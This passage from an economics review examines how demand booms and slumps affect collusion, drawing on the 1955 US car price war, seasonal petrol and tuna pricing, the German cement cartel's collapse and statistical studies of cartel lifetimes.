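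The economist David Rapson later re-examined the episode with a more flexible method that does not need such formulas. According to *The 1955 automobile price war?*, a post on a University of British Columbia blog, Rapson found that some of Bresnahan's assumptions may not hold and argued that the conclusions may be wrong. This challenge is serious because Bresnahan's test relies on small differences in how well two models fit the prices to distinguish collusion from competition. An error in the assumed relation between quality and cost could easily be as large as those differences. Such an error would not by itself show that the makers colluded in 1955, or that they competed in 1954 and 1956.

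The Cox test has a related weakness. In *Testing Firm Conduct*, Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues (2023) show that a test of whether a single model fits will, given enough data, reject even the true model of conduct if the assumptions about demand or cost are wrong. They recommend asking which of two models fits better, while allowing that both may be wrong. Bresnahan's ranking holds in all three years when the models are compared by the share of price variation they explain, but the gaps are only three or four percentage points and might be due to chance. Bresnahan also acknowledged that nobody had proved his statistics follow the usual distribution, because predicted sales in his model jump whenever two cars change places on the quality scale.

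Hong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct*, propose a test of the same idea that doesn't need a model of demand. They compare how a car's price responds to the specifications of its maker's other cars and to those of rivals' cars. If the makers collude, the two responses should be alike. The test would be a useful check on 1955, but it can fail when a maker's cars are closer substitutes for each other than for rivals' cars, as General Motors' large cars probably were.

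The price data also have a problem. Bresnahan used list prices from mid-April and did not correct for dealers' discounts, on the grounds that these were the same across models before 1959. Early in 1955, however, Time magazine reported that discounting dealers were helping to lift sales. A uniform discount would not affect a comparison between models in the same year, but if dealers cut some prices more than others, list prices would give a misleading picture of competition.

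### Styling and easy credit

Offer (1996), in *The American Automobile Frenzy of the 1950s*, attributes the decade's swings in car sales to competition in styling. In this account, the makers avoided competing on price and instead brought out new designs more often. Buyers were moving from high-status cars to the best-equipped versions of the cheaper makes, so the shift towards less expensive cars in 1955 could have happened without a price war.

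The two explanations are partly compatible, since firms can collude on price while competing in design. Styling could also have distorted Bresnahan's test, because his measure of quality includes a car's size and power but nothing about its looks except whether it is a hardtop. But more attractive cars should have sold for more, so styling does not explain why prices fell in 1955.

Easy credit is another possible cause of the surge in sales. Time reported in 1955 that in most American cities a buyer could get a new car with little or nothing down and take three or even five years to pay, and that buyers expected wage increases to make the 1956 models dearer. Both would have encouraged people to buy early, which would also explain part of the fall in sales a year later. Bresnahan found less sign of this than he expected, since his estimates of buyers' tastes were much the same in 1956 as in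 1954. They did suggest that used cars competed more strongly with new ones in 1956, as one would expect after a year of record sales. Easy credit, like styling, can explain the higher sales but not the lower prices.

### Did the boom cause the price war?

Rotemberg and Saloner point out that GNP fell by 1% in 1954, then grew by 7% in 1955 and 2% in 1956. The makers therefore competed in the one year of strong growth, as the theory predicts if firms can only collude fully or compete. Rotemberg and Saloner also write that car output fell by 44% after 1955, but that must be a slip, since Bresnahan's figures show a fall of 27%.

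GNP is weak evidence for their reading. Bresnahan describes 1955 as a mild expansion, and by his figures disposable income per head grew slightly faster in the 1956 model year (3.5%) than in the 1955 model year (3.1%). The theory is also about the level of demand, and both GNP and spending on other durable goods were higher in 1956 than in 1955. If general prosperity had broken the collusion, the collusion should not have recovered so soon. Some of the growth in 1955 also came from car sales that the price war had helped to raise.

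Bresnahan's calculation of what would have happened under collusion is better evidence for the theory. It implies that at nearly the same price, buyers would have bought about 25% more cars in 1955 than in the average of the years on either side. Demand for cars thus peaked temporarily, even though demand in general did not. Time also reported that many dealers were deeply worried about the following year and feared that current sales were coming at the expense of future ones. If the makers shared that fear, they had less to lose from a price war. This fits Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory as well as Rotemberg and Saloner's, so the episode is not evidence for one over the other.

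Whether a peak of that size could break collusion depends on how severe and lasting a punishment the carmakers expected for cheating. Suppose three identical firms can respond to each other only once a year, and demand is occasionally 25% above normal. If cheating leads to permanent competition, collusion fails in peak years but holds in normal ones only when the discount factor δ is between about 0.67 and 0.71. This means that the firms discount next year's profits at 40% to 50%, rates that seem implausibly high for large carmakers. If they expect a price war to last three years, the range is about 0.81 to 0.91, or discount rates of roughly 10% to 23%, which are more plausible.

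Limited capacity would have made cheating less tempting, as in Staiger and Wolak's model. Time's report on the discounting dealers also quoted Chrysler's president as saying that the company was selling cars faster than it could make them. But he said this early in the model year, and the makers may have been able to expand output later.

Even if Bresnahan was right about how the carmakers behaved, his test does not show why their behavior changed. Ellison notes that the study contains no account of executives talking to each other or of anything going wrong between them. A single episode also cannot establish a pattern. Bresnahan examined only three years, because price controls had ended in early 1953 and serious foreign competition began in 1957. If the carmakers had competed in one of those years for reasons unrelated to demand, that year would still have had a one-in-three chance of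 being the year of fastest growth.

The episode also fits Green and Porter's theory that unexpectedly weak demand sets off temporary price wars. Output had fallen by 10% in 1954, and the makers were colluding again in 1956. When a student asked why collusion would fail for only one year, Ellison suggested a similar explanation. One maker might have suspected another's dealers of secretly cutting prices, and the industry might then have competed for a year as punishment. But trade journals published production figures every month, so the carmakers knew far more about each other's output than the firms in Green and Porter's model do.

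## Petrol stations and supermarkets at predictable peaks

Nobody knows whether the carmakers of 1955 expected their record sales to last. Petrol stations can predict demand more easily because people drive more every summer. A station may sell the same amount in May and September, but expect sales to rise after May and fall after September. By comparing such months, economists can hold current demand fixed and test whether expected demand affects prices.

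### Petrol margins in American cities

Borenstein and Shepard (1996), in *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, used monthly data on sales and prices in 43 American cities from 1986 to 1991. They tested whether the retail margin in one month depended on the demand and cost that stations could expect in the next. Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory implies that it should if the stations collude, because stations that expect larger profits have more to lose from a price war.

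Petrol stations can foresee demand because it varies with the seasons. Eriksson (2001) points out in *Price Responses to Changes in Costs and Demand* that they can also partly foresee their costs, since a change in the international price of petrol takes time to reach local wholesale markets.

The results agreed with the theory. At a given level of current demand and cost, margins were higher when stations could expect demand to rise, and lower when they could expect costs to rise. The working paper, Borenstein and Shepard (1993), estimated the size of these effects across 59 cities. The current margin was about 3.7% higher when expected demand for the next month was 10% higher, and about 3.7% lower when the next month's wholesale price was 10% higher. On a margin of 10 cents a gallon, either effect is less than half a cent.

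An expected fall in costs has the same effect as an expected rise in demand because both raise future collusive profits. Suppose demand is 400(1 − p), where p is the price, and each unit costs 0.20. The monopoly profit is 64. If the cost falls to 0.10, the profit rises to 81, just as it would if the cost stayed at 0.20 and demand grew by 27%.

The cost result also helps to rule out other explanations, such as sellers storing petrol. A seller who expects strong demand next month may hold some stock back, which raises the price today. The same seller should also hold stock back when wholesale prices are about to rise, because petrol bought today will then be worth more. That should raise the margin over today's wholesale price, but Borenstein and Shepard found that it fell.

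Another explanation is customer loyalty, as in the customer markets that Rotemberg and Woodford compared with collusion. If drivers tend to return to the same station, a station that expects a profitable summer should cut its price in spring to attract them. The three theories make different predictions:

| | Margin today if demand is about to rise | Margin today if wholesale prices are about to rise |
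|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Higher | Lower |
| Inventories | Higher | Higher |
| Customer loyalty | Lower | Higher |
| Borenstein and Shepard's finding | Higher | Lower |

Slow price changes could also produce part of this pattern. If the wholesale price has started to climb and retail prices have not caught up, margins are low while costs are still expected to rise. Borenstein and Shepard adjusted their measure of the seasonal margin for this lag. According to Eriksson, who reproduces their seasonal averages, the adjusted margin is still higher when demand is about to grow than when it is about to shrink, at roughly equal levels of demand.

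The estimated effect of expected demand is much larger than the basic model implies. Suppose cheating ends collusion permanently and firms discount future profits at 1% a month. Next month's profit is then only about 1% of what a firm would lose by cheating, so if next month's demand is 10% higher, the highest margin that firms can sustain today should rise by only 0.1%. A rise next month often means several good months are coming, but even if demand follows a smooth yearly cycle, the margin should rise by only about 0.4%, compared with the 3.7% in the working paper.

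The estimate is easier to explain if stations expect a price war to end after some months. If the war lasts three months, next month's profit is about a third of the loss, and the predicted effect is 3.3%. With a smooth yearly cycle, a war of eight or nine months would give roughly the estimated effect. These durations are not absurd for petrol stations, but without evidence on how long stations expect price wars to last, part of the effect could still come from something other than collusion.

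### Sweden and Spain

Eriksson ran a similar test on Swedish data from 1980 to 1996 and found no support for the theory. Sweden looks like a good place to find the effect, since petrol sales are 42% higher in July than in January and the seven largest chains have 95% of the market. Eriksson measured the margin as the list price minus fuel tax and the Rotterdam market price of petrol. The margin averaged 0.87 kronor a litre, out of a price of 4.89 before value-added tax.

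Eriksson also looked at large increases in fuel tax. When drivers know a tax increase is coming, they fill their tanks beforehand, which raises demand briefly and lowers it afterwards. If the chains could barely sustain collusion, they should have accepted lower margins during the rush. Margins did not follow this prediction either, although the rush cannot be very large because drivers can store little petrol.

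These results do not show that the Swedish chains were competing, because swings in demand affect collusive prices only within a limited range of discount factors. For seven equal firms that can respond to each other within a month and punish cheating permanently, a smooth cycle as large as Sweden's affects collusive prices only if the monthly discount factor δ is between about 0.857 and 0.876. That range implies a discount rate of 14% to 17% a month, which is hard to believe of oil companies. As with the carmakers, shorter punishments would make the required discount rates more reasonable.

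Eriksson thinks differences in market structure could explain why the American and Swedish results disagree. In Sweden, the chains own their stations or set prices for their franchisees, and they usually all charge the same list price. In the United States, independent sellers of unbranded petrol have a large share of the market. Collusion may have been secure enough in Sweden to survive the summer peak, while it barely held in American cities, but Eriksson's results are equally consistent with no collusion in Sweden.

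Evidence from Spain gives some support to the American result. The Spanish petrol market had gone from a state monopoly to a private industry in which one company, Repsol, held a large share at every stage from refining to retail. Perdiguero (2010), in *Dynamic pricing in the spanish gasoline market*, tested whether prices after this change fitted a model of tacit collusion. According to a summary by García and colleagues, Perdiguero found that current margins rose with expected demand and concluded that the companies' behaviour was consistent with tacit collusion. This finding alone is weaker evidence than the pair of American results, because inventories could also make margins rise when sellers expect strong demand.

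### Why tuna is cheaper during Lent

Supermarkets have predictable peaks too. Americans buy more canned tuna during Lent, the weeks before Easter when many Christians avoid meat, and more beer around the Fourth of July. Shops often charge less for these products at those times, even though demand is higher.

MacDonald (2000), in *Demand, Information, and Competition*, found that the prices of seasonal foods fall at demand peaks and that cheaper farm products are not the reason. The falls were much larger in markets with several rival brands than in those where one brand dominated. Rotemberg and Saloner's theory could explain this, since a dominant brand has little need to collude. MacDonald's explanation is that sellers advertise more when many people want a product, because advertising is then more worthwhile, and shoppers therefore learn more about prices.

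MacDonald identified peaks from the sales figures, so low prices may have caused some of the peaks. Chevalier, Kashyap and Rossi (2003), in *Why Don't Prices Rise During Periods of Peak Demand?*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance when demand for each product should be high. They used weekly scanner data from Dominick's, a supermarket chain with about a quarter of the Chicago market. The data begin in September 1989, cover about 400 weeks and 29 product categories, and include both wholesale and retail prices.

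The test compares peaks in all grocery shopping with peaks in demand for a single product. Supermarkets compete for whole baskets of groceries, so a shop that undercuts its rivals gains most when people are buying a lot of everything, as they do before Thanksgiving and Christmas. If supermarkets collude as Rotemberg and Saloner describe, prices should fall then. Lent raises demand for tuna but has little effect on total grocery shopping, so tuna should not become cheaper.

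Chevalier, Kashyap and Rossi found that products became cheaper when demand for them peaked, even when shopping in general was not at a peak. Supermarkets were also more likely to advertise the products at those times. The researchers concluded that the best explanation was loss-leader advertising, in which a shop sells one product cheaply to bring in customers who will also buy others.

They used Lal and Matutes's (1994) version of the theory, in which shoppers learn the prices of unadvertised goods only when they reach the shop. By then they have made the trip, so the shop can charge them the most they are willing to pay. Shoppers foresee this and stay at home unless an advertised bargain makes up for the cost of the trip. Suppose the trip costs a shopper $3 in time and fuel, and a can of tuna is worth $1 to her. During Lent she wants five cans, so a price of 40 cents saves her $3, enough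 to cover the trip. At other times she wants only two, and even free tuna would save her only $2. The shop therefore advertises tuna during Lent and something else the rest of the year.

The test is evidence against collusion among supermarkets, but it is weaker evidence about the companies that make the tuna. They know that the Lent peak will end. Rotemberg and Saloner would expect collusion to be under strain at such a peak, as would Haltiwanger and Harrington. Chevalier, Kashyap and Rossi concentrated on the supermarkets because retail prices appeared to fall more than wholesale prices. If collusion among the makers had weakened, one would expect most of the fall to be in wholesale prices.

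### Cheaper brands and more price-sensitive shoppers

Nevo and Hatzitaskos (2005), in *Why Does the Average Price of Tuna Fall During Lent?*, used the same Chicago data to argue that much of the fall came from shoppers switching to cheaper brands rather than from price cuts. Chevalier, Kashyap and Rossi had mostly measured prices with an average that gave more weight to better-selling items, so it fell when shoppers switched. Suppose one brand costs $0.60 and another $1.00, and the cheap brand's share of sales rises from 20% to 60% during Lent. The average price drops from $0.92 to $0.76, or by 17%, although neither brand's price has changed.

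Similarly, two fairly cheap tuna products nearly tripled their market share during Lent without cutting their prices, while some of their competitors did cut theirs. When Nevo and Hatzitaskos kept the weights in the price index fixed, the price falls in the supposed loss leaders were much smaller, and some disappeared. They suggest that people may care less about quality when they put tuna in a casserole instead of a salad, or when they bring beer to a party where others will drink most of it.

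Nevo and Hatzitaskos attribute the remaining price cuts partly to shoppers becoming more sensitive to price. They estimated demand for individual tuna products and found this change during Lent, with similar signs in other products. A monopolist has no rivals who could cheat or retaliate, but it too cuts its price when buyers become more sensitive. If its product costs $0.60 to supply, it will charge $0.80 when a 1% price increase loses it 4% of its sales, but only $0.75 when it loses 5%. A low price at a peak is therefore not in itself evidence that collusion has weakened.

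Chevalier, Kashyap and Rossi found no increase in price sensitivity, but they looked at whole product categories. Shoppers may buy about the same amount of tuna whatever it costs and still switch readily between brands. This switching matters a great deal to a brand's maker but less to a supermarket that sells all the brands. Nevo and Hatzitaskos's explanation is therefore more convincing for price cuts that begin with the makers than for cuts in the supermarket's own margin.

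They also raise two objections to the loss-leader theory. If shops use tuna to attract customers during Lent, advertising it should raise sales more during Lent than at other times, but they found no sign of this. The savings are also so small that a shop could easily find a better way to attract customers. A can cost about 80 cents. Even at 20 cents off, a shopper who bought five cans would save only a dollar, and the actual discounts were much smaller.

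Later evidence from a national sample also suggests that prices fall at seasonal peaks because buyers become more sensitive to price. Butters, Sacks and Seo (2025), in *Why Do Retail Prices Fall During Seasonal Demand Peaks?*, examined widely sold products in dozens of categories. Demand in the median category varied by about 20% with the seasons, while prices varied by only 1.5% on average and usually moved in the opposite direction. In most categories, demand rose mainly because more households bought the product, and it became more price-sensitive as it peaked. In an earlier version of the paper, Butters and colleagues reported that the households who entered the market at the peak responded more to promotions, and that prices fell for unadvertised products as well as advertised ones. Loss leaders have to be advertised to attract shoppers, so loss-leader pricing can't explain the falls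 in unadvertised prices. More price-sensitive buyers can explain most of the seasonal pattern, leaving little to attribute to weaker collusion.

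## The German cement cartel's collapse when demand fell

Six German cement producers ran an illegal cartel from at least 1991 until February 2002. The court cases that followed documented their quotas, cheating and quarrels, so economists did not have to infer from prices whether the firms were colluding, as they had with American cement, cars, petrol and tuna. In *The discontent cartel member and cartel collapse*, Harrington, Hüschelrath and colleagues (2015) combine these records with customers' invoices to explain why the cartel ended. They trace the collapse to one member, Readymix, which had built a large plant for a construction boom that ended in the late 1990s.

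### Market shares fixed by the past

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, exposed an earlier cement cartel in 1987. The industry then feared that prices would collapse, according to *Grauzementkartell* (2013), a ruling by the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof). At a meeting of their trade association in March 1990, the leading producers agreed that each would keep to its existing market share and that a company losing share would first telephone its rivals.

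The cartel members set quotas region by region, mostly based on past figures. In the south, they used average market shares from 1979 to 1989, which gave HeidelbergCement 40.6%, Schwenk 19.4% and Dyckerhoff 11.3%. In the east, where the companies had just bought state-owned plants, they kept the quotas of the communist period. Members reported their output to the trade association so that they could check on each other.

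Harrington and colleagues found that cartels in vitamins, citric acid and several other chemicals had also based their quotas on past sales. Firms easily agree that prices should rise but quarrel over how much each should sell, so they use past sales to decide. However, a member can then grow only if the whole market grows or the cartel takes sales from outsiders.

### The plant at Rüdersdorf

Readymix belonged to both the eastern and western cartels. After reunification, the industry expected a long period of rebuilding in the east, and Readymix invested heavily in a plant at Rüdersdorf, near Berlin. The plant's kilns could make 1.4 million tonnes a year in 1993 and 2.4 million by 1999, which was 40% of Readymix's German capacity.

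At first Readymix got round its quota by hiding output. Dyckerhoff calculated that Readymix failed to report about 4.0 million of the 10.4 million tonnes it made at Rüdersdorf between 1993 and 1997. Readymix put the figure at 2.9 million. When the other cartel members found out, they negotiated instead of starting a price war. Readymix went back to its quota and, as compensation, gave Schwenk 70,500 tonnes of that quota a year from 1999 to 2001. Readymix disliked its share, but according to the court documents it "choked back its anger" because at that point it wanted to avoid open competition.

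By then demand was falling. Builders put up about 65,000 new buildings in eastern Germany in 1997 but only 34,000 in 2002. Readymix's British parent company said in its annual report for 1999 that the region had over-capacity. In November 2001, Readymix announced that it would start supplying cement to its own concrete works in southern Germany, which had been buying from members of the southern cartel. It began in February 2002, and those members lost the sales.

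### A share worth keeping only if the market grows

Harrington and colleagues built a model to show how a firm could willingly join a cartel and later destroy it. In the model, each member has a fixed share of the market and a limited capacity. A firm that undercuts the others can sell at full capacity for one period. After that, all firms compete and none makes a profit.

Suppose four firms have a quarter of the market each, the market buys 100 units a period at the collusive price, and the margin is 1 per unit. One firm can make 70 units and the others 50 each. If δ is 0.6, a firm that complies permanently earns 25 a period, which is worth 25/(1 − 0.6) = 62.5. The large firm would earn 70 by cheating, so it cheats. If the market grows by a fraction g and then stays at that size, the large firm complies only if

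62.5(1 + g) ≥ 70, or g ≥ 12%.

At 12% growth its temptation falls from 45 to 42, because it gives up more sales by leaving the agreement, and the punishment rises from 37.5 to 42. The other firms are in a much safer position:

| Market sales per period | Value of complying | Value of cheating, capacity 70 | Value of cheating, capacity 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 70 | 50 |
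| 112 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| 140 | 87.5 | 70 | 50 |

The large firm cheats even if demand stays flat, while the others would tolerate a fall of 20%. In Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, an expected fall in demand reduces every member's future profits and weakens their incentives to collude equally. Here, only the large firm no longer wants to collude. The others could save the cartel by each giving up one percentage point of the market. The large firm's share would rise to 28%, which is worth exactly 70, and theirs would still be worth 60.

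The model rules this out by treating the shares as fixed. It also assumes that the other firms don't know how much the large firm can produce. In the example, when the market has failed to grow, the other firms keep colluding only if they think there is at least a 76% chance that the large firm's capacity is 50, like theirs. Otherwise they would undercut it first.

The large firm may still comply at first, while it waits to see whether the market will grow. If the market would grow by 40%, a 29% chance of growth is enough for the firm to comply. It then gives up some profit now for the prospect of a share worth 87.5, and it can still cheat one period later if the market doesn't grow.

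The model fits Readymix's investment and its eventual break with the cartel, but not everything in between. Readymix did its worst secret cheating while eastern construction was growing, when it should have complied according to the model. Secret cheating is impossible in the model because every firm sees what the others have sold, whereas Readymix could falsify its reports. Readymix then kept to the agreement for several years after construction had turned down. Once the other firms had discovered the hidden output, they can hardly have thought that Readymix was content with its quota. Harrington and colleagues present the model only to illustrate that such a collapse can happen among firms that all act in their own interest.

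### Prices after the break

The invoices came from Cartel Damage Claims, a Brussels company that buys customers' claims for compensation and pursues them against the cartel. They record about 500,000 transactions by 36 customers between January 1993 and December 2005. Harrington and colleagues used only the transactions for standard Portland cement from the six cartel members' German plants and converted the prices to 2005 euros.

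During the cartel, customers paid an average of about €68 a tonne after discounts. Allowing for differences between buyers and sellers, Harrington and colleagues estimated that this net price was €16 lower after February 2002, with no significant difference between Readymix and the other members. But Readymix cut its list price by €40 and gave smaller discounts, while its rivals cut their list prices by only €7 and gave larger discounts. Readymix's list price averaged €44.82 in 2002, well below the €62.69 that the other members' customers had paid after discounts in 2001.

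A secret discount reaches only the buyers who negotiate with the seller, while a low list price is visible to all buyers and rivals. Harrington and colleagues infer that Readymix had given up on the cartel and was trying to win new customers. Their sample is too small to show whether it won them.

Their yearly estimates suggest that Readymix moved first and that the others then went further. The table shows net prices compared with 1993–97, in euros a tonne:

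| | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readymix | −8.9 | −20.1 | −13.2 | −14.1 |
| Other members | −13.8 | −14.7 | −26.9 | −18.6 |

The figures for 2001 are very imprecise, so the size of the first price cut is uncertain. The price gap in 2003 is statistically significant, and by then the other firms were undercutting the one that had broken the agreement.

Hüschelrath and Veith (2011), in *The Impact of Cartelization on Pricing Dynamics*, studied about 340,000 transactions from the same source and included producers outside the cartel. Rebates rose from about 20% of the list price during the cartel to nearly 40% towards the end of 2003. Their regressions imply that cartel members cut list prices by about €9 a tonne after the breakdown but net prices by about €16, so list prices alone understate the collapse. Outsiders had also charged more while the cartel lasted, and they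 cut both prices by €16 to €19. Hüschelrath and Veith suggest that the members kept list prices up because courts may calculate damages from the official price index, which follows list prices more closely than net prices.

Prices fell partly because cartel members retaliated against one that had deviated. E.CA Economics, which advised the appeal court, describes in *How to deal with price wars in cartel damages estimations* (2012) a low-price strategy called "Operation Skunk" that aimed to eliminate the deviating member. Prices fell below the long-run average cost of making cement, and some sales may have been below marginal cost. This punishment was harsher than the one in Harrington and colleagues' model, where prices fall only to cost, but it was temporary, and prices began to recover about a year after the authority searched the companies' offices in July 2002.

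Economists disagree about how much of the price fall was due to the end of collusion. Hüschelrath, Müller and Veith (2012), in *Concrete Shoes for Competition*, estimated that the cartel had raised prices by 20% to 26%. Frank and Schliffke, in *The post-cartel equilibrium puzzle in the German cement market*, object that this estimate ignores the punishment phase and is more than twice as high as it should be. E.CA Economics excluded the price war from its benchmark and estimated an increase of 7–8%, or about €5 a tonne. If that is right, the end of collusion accounts for only about a third of the €16 fall. Readymix would also have had less to lose from a return to normal competition than the price collapse suggests, although it still had to survive the price war.

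### Did the authorities end the cartel?

When it fined the six companies about €660 million in April 2003, the Bundeskartellamt (2003) attributed its success mainly to its own leniency programme, which offers lower fines to firms that confess, and to a new unit for fighting cartels. It had introduced the programme in April 2000 and set up the unit in March 2002, according to a summary of its activity report (Bundeskartellamt, 2003).

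The unit and the searches came too late to explain Readymix's announcement of November 2001. They could still have caused the fall in prices, which E.CA Economics dates to the weeks after the searches. Hüschelrath and Veith instead find a break between December 2001 and February 2002, but their method makes this date unreliable. Customers received many rebates at the end of the year, and the researchers spread these over all twelve months, so a rebate negotiated in August 2002 would lower the recorded price for January.

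Readymix's list prices don't have this problem, because they come directly from the invoices. They averaged €51 less in 2002 than in 1993–97, and €62 less in 2003. A €62 cut starting in March 2002 would have lowered that year's average by about €52, whereas one starting in July would have lowered it by only €31. Readymix therefore probably cut its prices well before the searches.

Leniency is harder to rule out as a cause of the collapse, because the programme was already in place when Readymix made its announcement. A member that fears another will confess first has less reason to stay. Hüschelrath and Veith name Readymix as the firm that disclosed the cartel, although the Bundeskartellamt said only that it had acted on information from the construction industry. The Irish Times' *German cement firms face fines of €660m over price-fixing* reported that Readymix was fined €12 million and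 HeidelbergCement €251.5 million. But a firm that had already left the cartel had no collusive profits to lose by confessing, so the confession could have been a result of the collapse. Readymix also took over its rivals' sales in the south, which a half-used plant explains and fear of a fine does not.

Cheap imports from eastern Europe had troubled the cartel for years, and members repeatedly compensated each other for the sales they lost. But imports had peaked in the mid-1990s and were much lower by 2002.

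A general loss of future profits is a stronger alternative to Harrington and colleagues' explanation, because German cement consumption had been falling since the late 1990s. But if that had been the main cause, several members would probably have become unwilling to collude. Harrington and colleagues found no sign that the other members cut prices after Readymix's announcement, which suggests that those members still hoped to save the arrangement. Producers across Germany had also closed many plants and exported more, so idle capacity was probably a bigger problem for Readymix than for the industry as a whole. However, the Bundesgerichtshof's ruling shows that two of the smaller agreements in the north, where Readymix was not a member of the cartel, had lapsed by early 2001, which Readymix's dissatisfaction cannot easily explain.

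Harrington and colleagues designed their model to fit this episode, so the episode cannot also test the model. It does show that a fall in demand can lead a single member to break up a cartel, and that the same member may cheat in a boom if it can hide its sales. A member may also stop cooperating without a slump. In the cartel for lysine, an animal-feed additive, the Korean producer Sewon had a quota of 37,000 tonnes for 1994, and the others offered it 39,000 for 1995. Sewon was expanding its capacity to 50,000 tonnes and wanted a quota to match. When the others refused, it stopped cooperating on quantities but offered to keep cooperating on prices.

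## Tests across many cartels and in the laboratory

The German records explain one collapse in detail, but a single cartel may not be typical. Several economists have collected the histories of dozens or hundreds of cartels to see whether more broke up in booms or in slumps. Their results conflict, partly because they measure different outcomes. For example, a boom could lead more firms to form cartels while also shortening the lives of existing cartels and lowering collusive margins.

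Even the end of a cartel can be hard to date. The members of a cartel in organic peroxides, a group of industrial chemicals, fell out around 1992. Two of them later told the European Commission that one cartel had ended then and another had begun, while a third said the same agreement had merely worked badly for a while. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), who describe this case in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, count a cartel as ended when its members stop trying to collude. Their data therefore cannot show the price cuts in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, because firms in that model cut prices in a boom to keep colluding.

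### The business cycle and cartel lifetimes

Most studies of cartel lifetimes estimate a hazard, which is the chance that a cartel still intact at the start of a year breaks up during that year. They also estimate a hazard ratio for each influence, which is the factor by which it multiplies that chance. If a recession has a hazard ratio of 1.5, it raises a 10% chance of breakup to 15%.

*Cartel contract duration* (Suslow, 2005) applied this method to 71 international cartels from 1920 to 1939, when cartels could legally sign formal contracts. Fluctuations in industrial production accounted for most of the variation in how long the contracts lasted. García and colleagues count this as evidence that collusion is weaker in slumps, since recessions made cartels less stable. But Levenstein and Suslow report that both positive and negative volatility shortened cartels' lives, so unusually strong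 booms also threatened them. The period also included the Great Depression, whose effects may be a poor guide to those of ordinary recessions.

In a 1996 study of legal American export cartels between 1918 and 1965, Andrew Dick separated downturns that firms could anticipate from those they could not. He found that the cartels failed more often in anticipated downturns, while unanticipated changes had no significant effect. This supports Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, in which firms stop colluding because they expect demand to fall, over Green and Porter's, in which firms start a price war after an unexpected fall. However, Dick measured the cycle by export prices, which the cartels were trying to control.

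Levenstein and Suslow's own sample consists of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. Antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of them, so the study estimates separate hazards for "death by antitrust" and "natural death". Natural deaths include cartels that ended because a member confessed in return for leniency, since a firm that confesses has usually concluded that the cartel is no longer worth keeping.

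They tried four measures of the business cycle: growth in world output, American recessions, and two measures of how far world output departed from its expected path. None had a significant effect on natural deaths. They suggest that the swings of this period were too small to matter compared with those before the Second World War. In later work they say the published version of the study found a marginally significant effect of deviations from trend.

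Many of these cartels had also prepared for changes in demand. A third of them had rules for compensating members whose sales fell short of their quotas. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a producer that ended the year well above its quota had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such rules were significantly less likely to break up on their own.

Cartels that punished their members were more likely to die a natural death, although in theory the threat of punishment holds a cartel together. One explanation is that a threat that works is never carried out, so punishment is a sign that a cartel is already in trouble. Only 19% of the cartels punished anyone, and Levenstein and Suslow attribute just six break-ups mainly to cheating. Growing competition from outsiders ended others. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) point out in *What Determines Cartel Success?* that researchers have also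 struggled to tell whether a price war marks the end of a cartel or is how it survives.

Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, looked for an effect over a longer period with larger recessions. They studied 247 cartels from American cases brought between 1961 and 2013, leaving out those that rigged bids. The average cartel lasted 5.6 years, and about 18% of active cartels broke up each year. The business cycle again had no significant effect on whether cartels broke up.

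The estimate behind that result is very imprecise. When output was 1% above trend, the hazard was about 2.5% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% lower to 7% higher. Across the full range of the data, from output 3.7% below trend to 3% above it, the interval runs from a fall in the hazard of roughly half to a rise of roughly half. The study found no evidence of an effect, but it cannot rule out a sizeable one in either direction.

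### Interest rates and financially weak members

Interest rates had a clearer effect in the American sample. The hazard of a break-up was 8% higher for each additional percentage point in the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate, with a confidence interval of 1% to 15%. A two-point increase would therefore raise the yearly chance of a break-up from 18% to about 21%.

Higher interest rates make future profits worth less today and so reduce the punishment for cheating. If r is the interest rate and τ is the time that rivals need to respond, the discount factor is

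δ = e^(−rτ).

If rivals need a year to respond, raising the interest rate from 5% to 10% lowers δ from 0.95 to 0.90. If they need only a month, δ falls from 0.996 to 0.992. The interest rate therefore matters more when rivals respond slowly.

But even if responses took a year, these changes look too small to break up most cartels. The median cartel in the sample had four members, so the threshold for δ in the basic model is 0.75. With a year's delay, the real interest rate would have to be about 29% to bring δ that low, and it never exceeded 9.3% in the sample. Interest rates can explain the result only if many cartels were already close to failing for other reasons, such as punishments that would not last.

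The result could also reflect the timing of prosecutions. Authorities broke up many cartels in the 1970s and 1980s, and real interest rates were high for much of the 1980s. The data do not show why each cartel ended, so the study cannot separate the effect of prosecutions from that of interest rates. But many cartels also broke up in the mid-1970s, when real rates were negative, so prosecutions did not always coincide with high rates.

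In the sample of 81 international cartels, market interest rates had no effect, but a cartel was much more likely to break down on its own if one of its members earned too little to cover its interest payments. The second result is easier to reconcile with the theory, because a firm that may go bankrupt discounts future profits both for interest and for the chance that it will not be there to earn them. If it has a 25% chance of closing within a year and the interest rate is 5%, its δ is about 0.75 × 0.95, or 0.71, which is below the threshold for four firms. Its rivals may also start a price war to hasten its exit, as Fershtman and Pakes argued in 2000.

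The same measure of financial weakness was not significant in the American sample. Most members of those cartels were private companies that published no accounts, so Levenstein and Suslow had to use figures for listed firms in the same industry. Those figures may be a poor measure of the cartel members' own finances.

A slump could break up a cartel by leaving more firms unable to pay their debts. But interest rates usually fall in a recession, which makes the remaining firms more patient. These opposing effects may be one reason output alone predicts break-ups so poorly.

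### When firms form cartels

The theories in the earlier sections explain when firms stop colluding, but not why competing firms start. In *Collusion and Antitrust Filings over the Business Cycle*, Khan and Strathearn (2018) extend Haltiwanger and Harrington's model to cover this decision. In their model, firms form a cartel when the expected extra profit exceeds the expected fines. At the same level of demand, they expect more profit if demand is rising than if it is falling, so more cartels form in an expansion and fewer break up.

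Evidence from Finland agrees with this prediction. Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen studied 109 legal cartels in Finnish manufacturing between 1951 and 1990. For many industries and years they did not know whether a cartel existed, so they used a hidden Markov model, which estimates the chances of moving between competition and collusion from the years with records. They put the chance of forming a cartel at about 20%, and it rose after positive shocks to national output. Khan and Strathearn report that the chance of an existing cartel continuing also rose.

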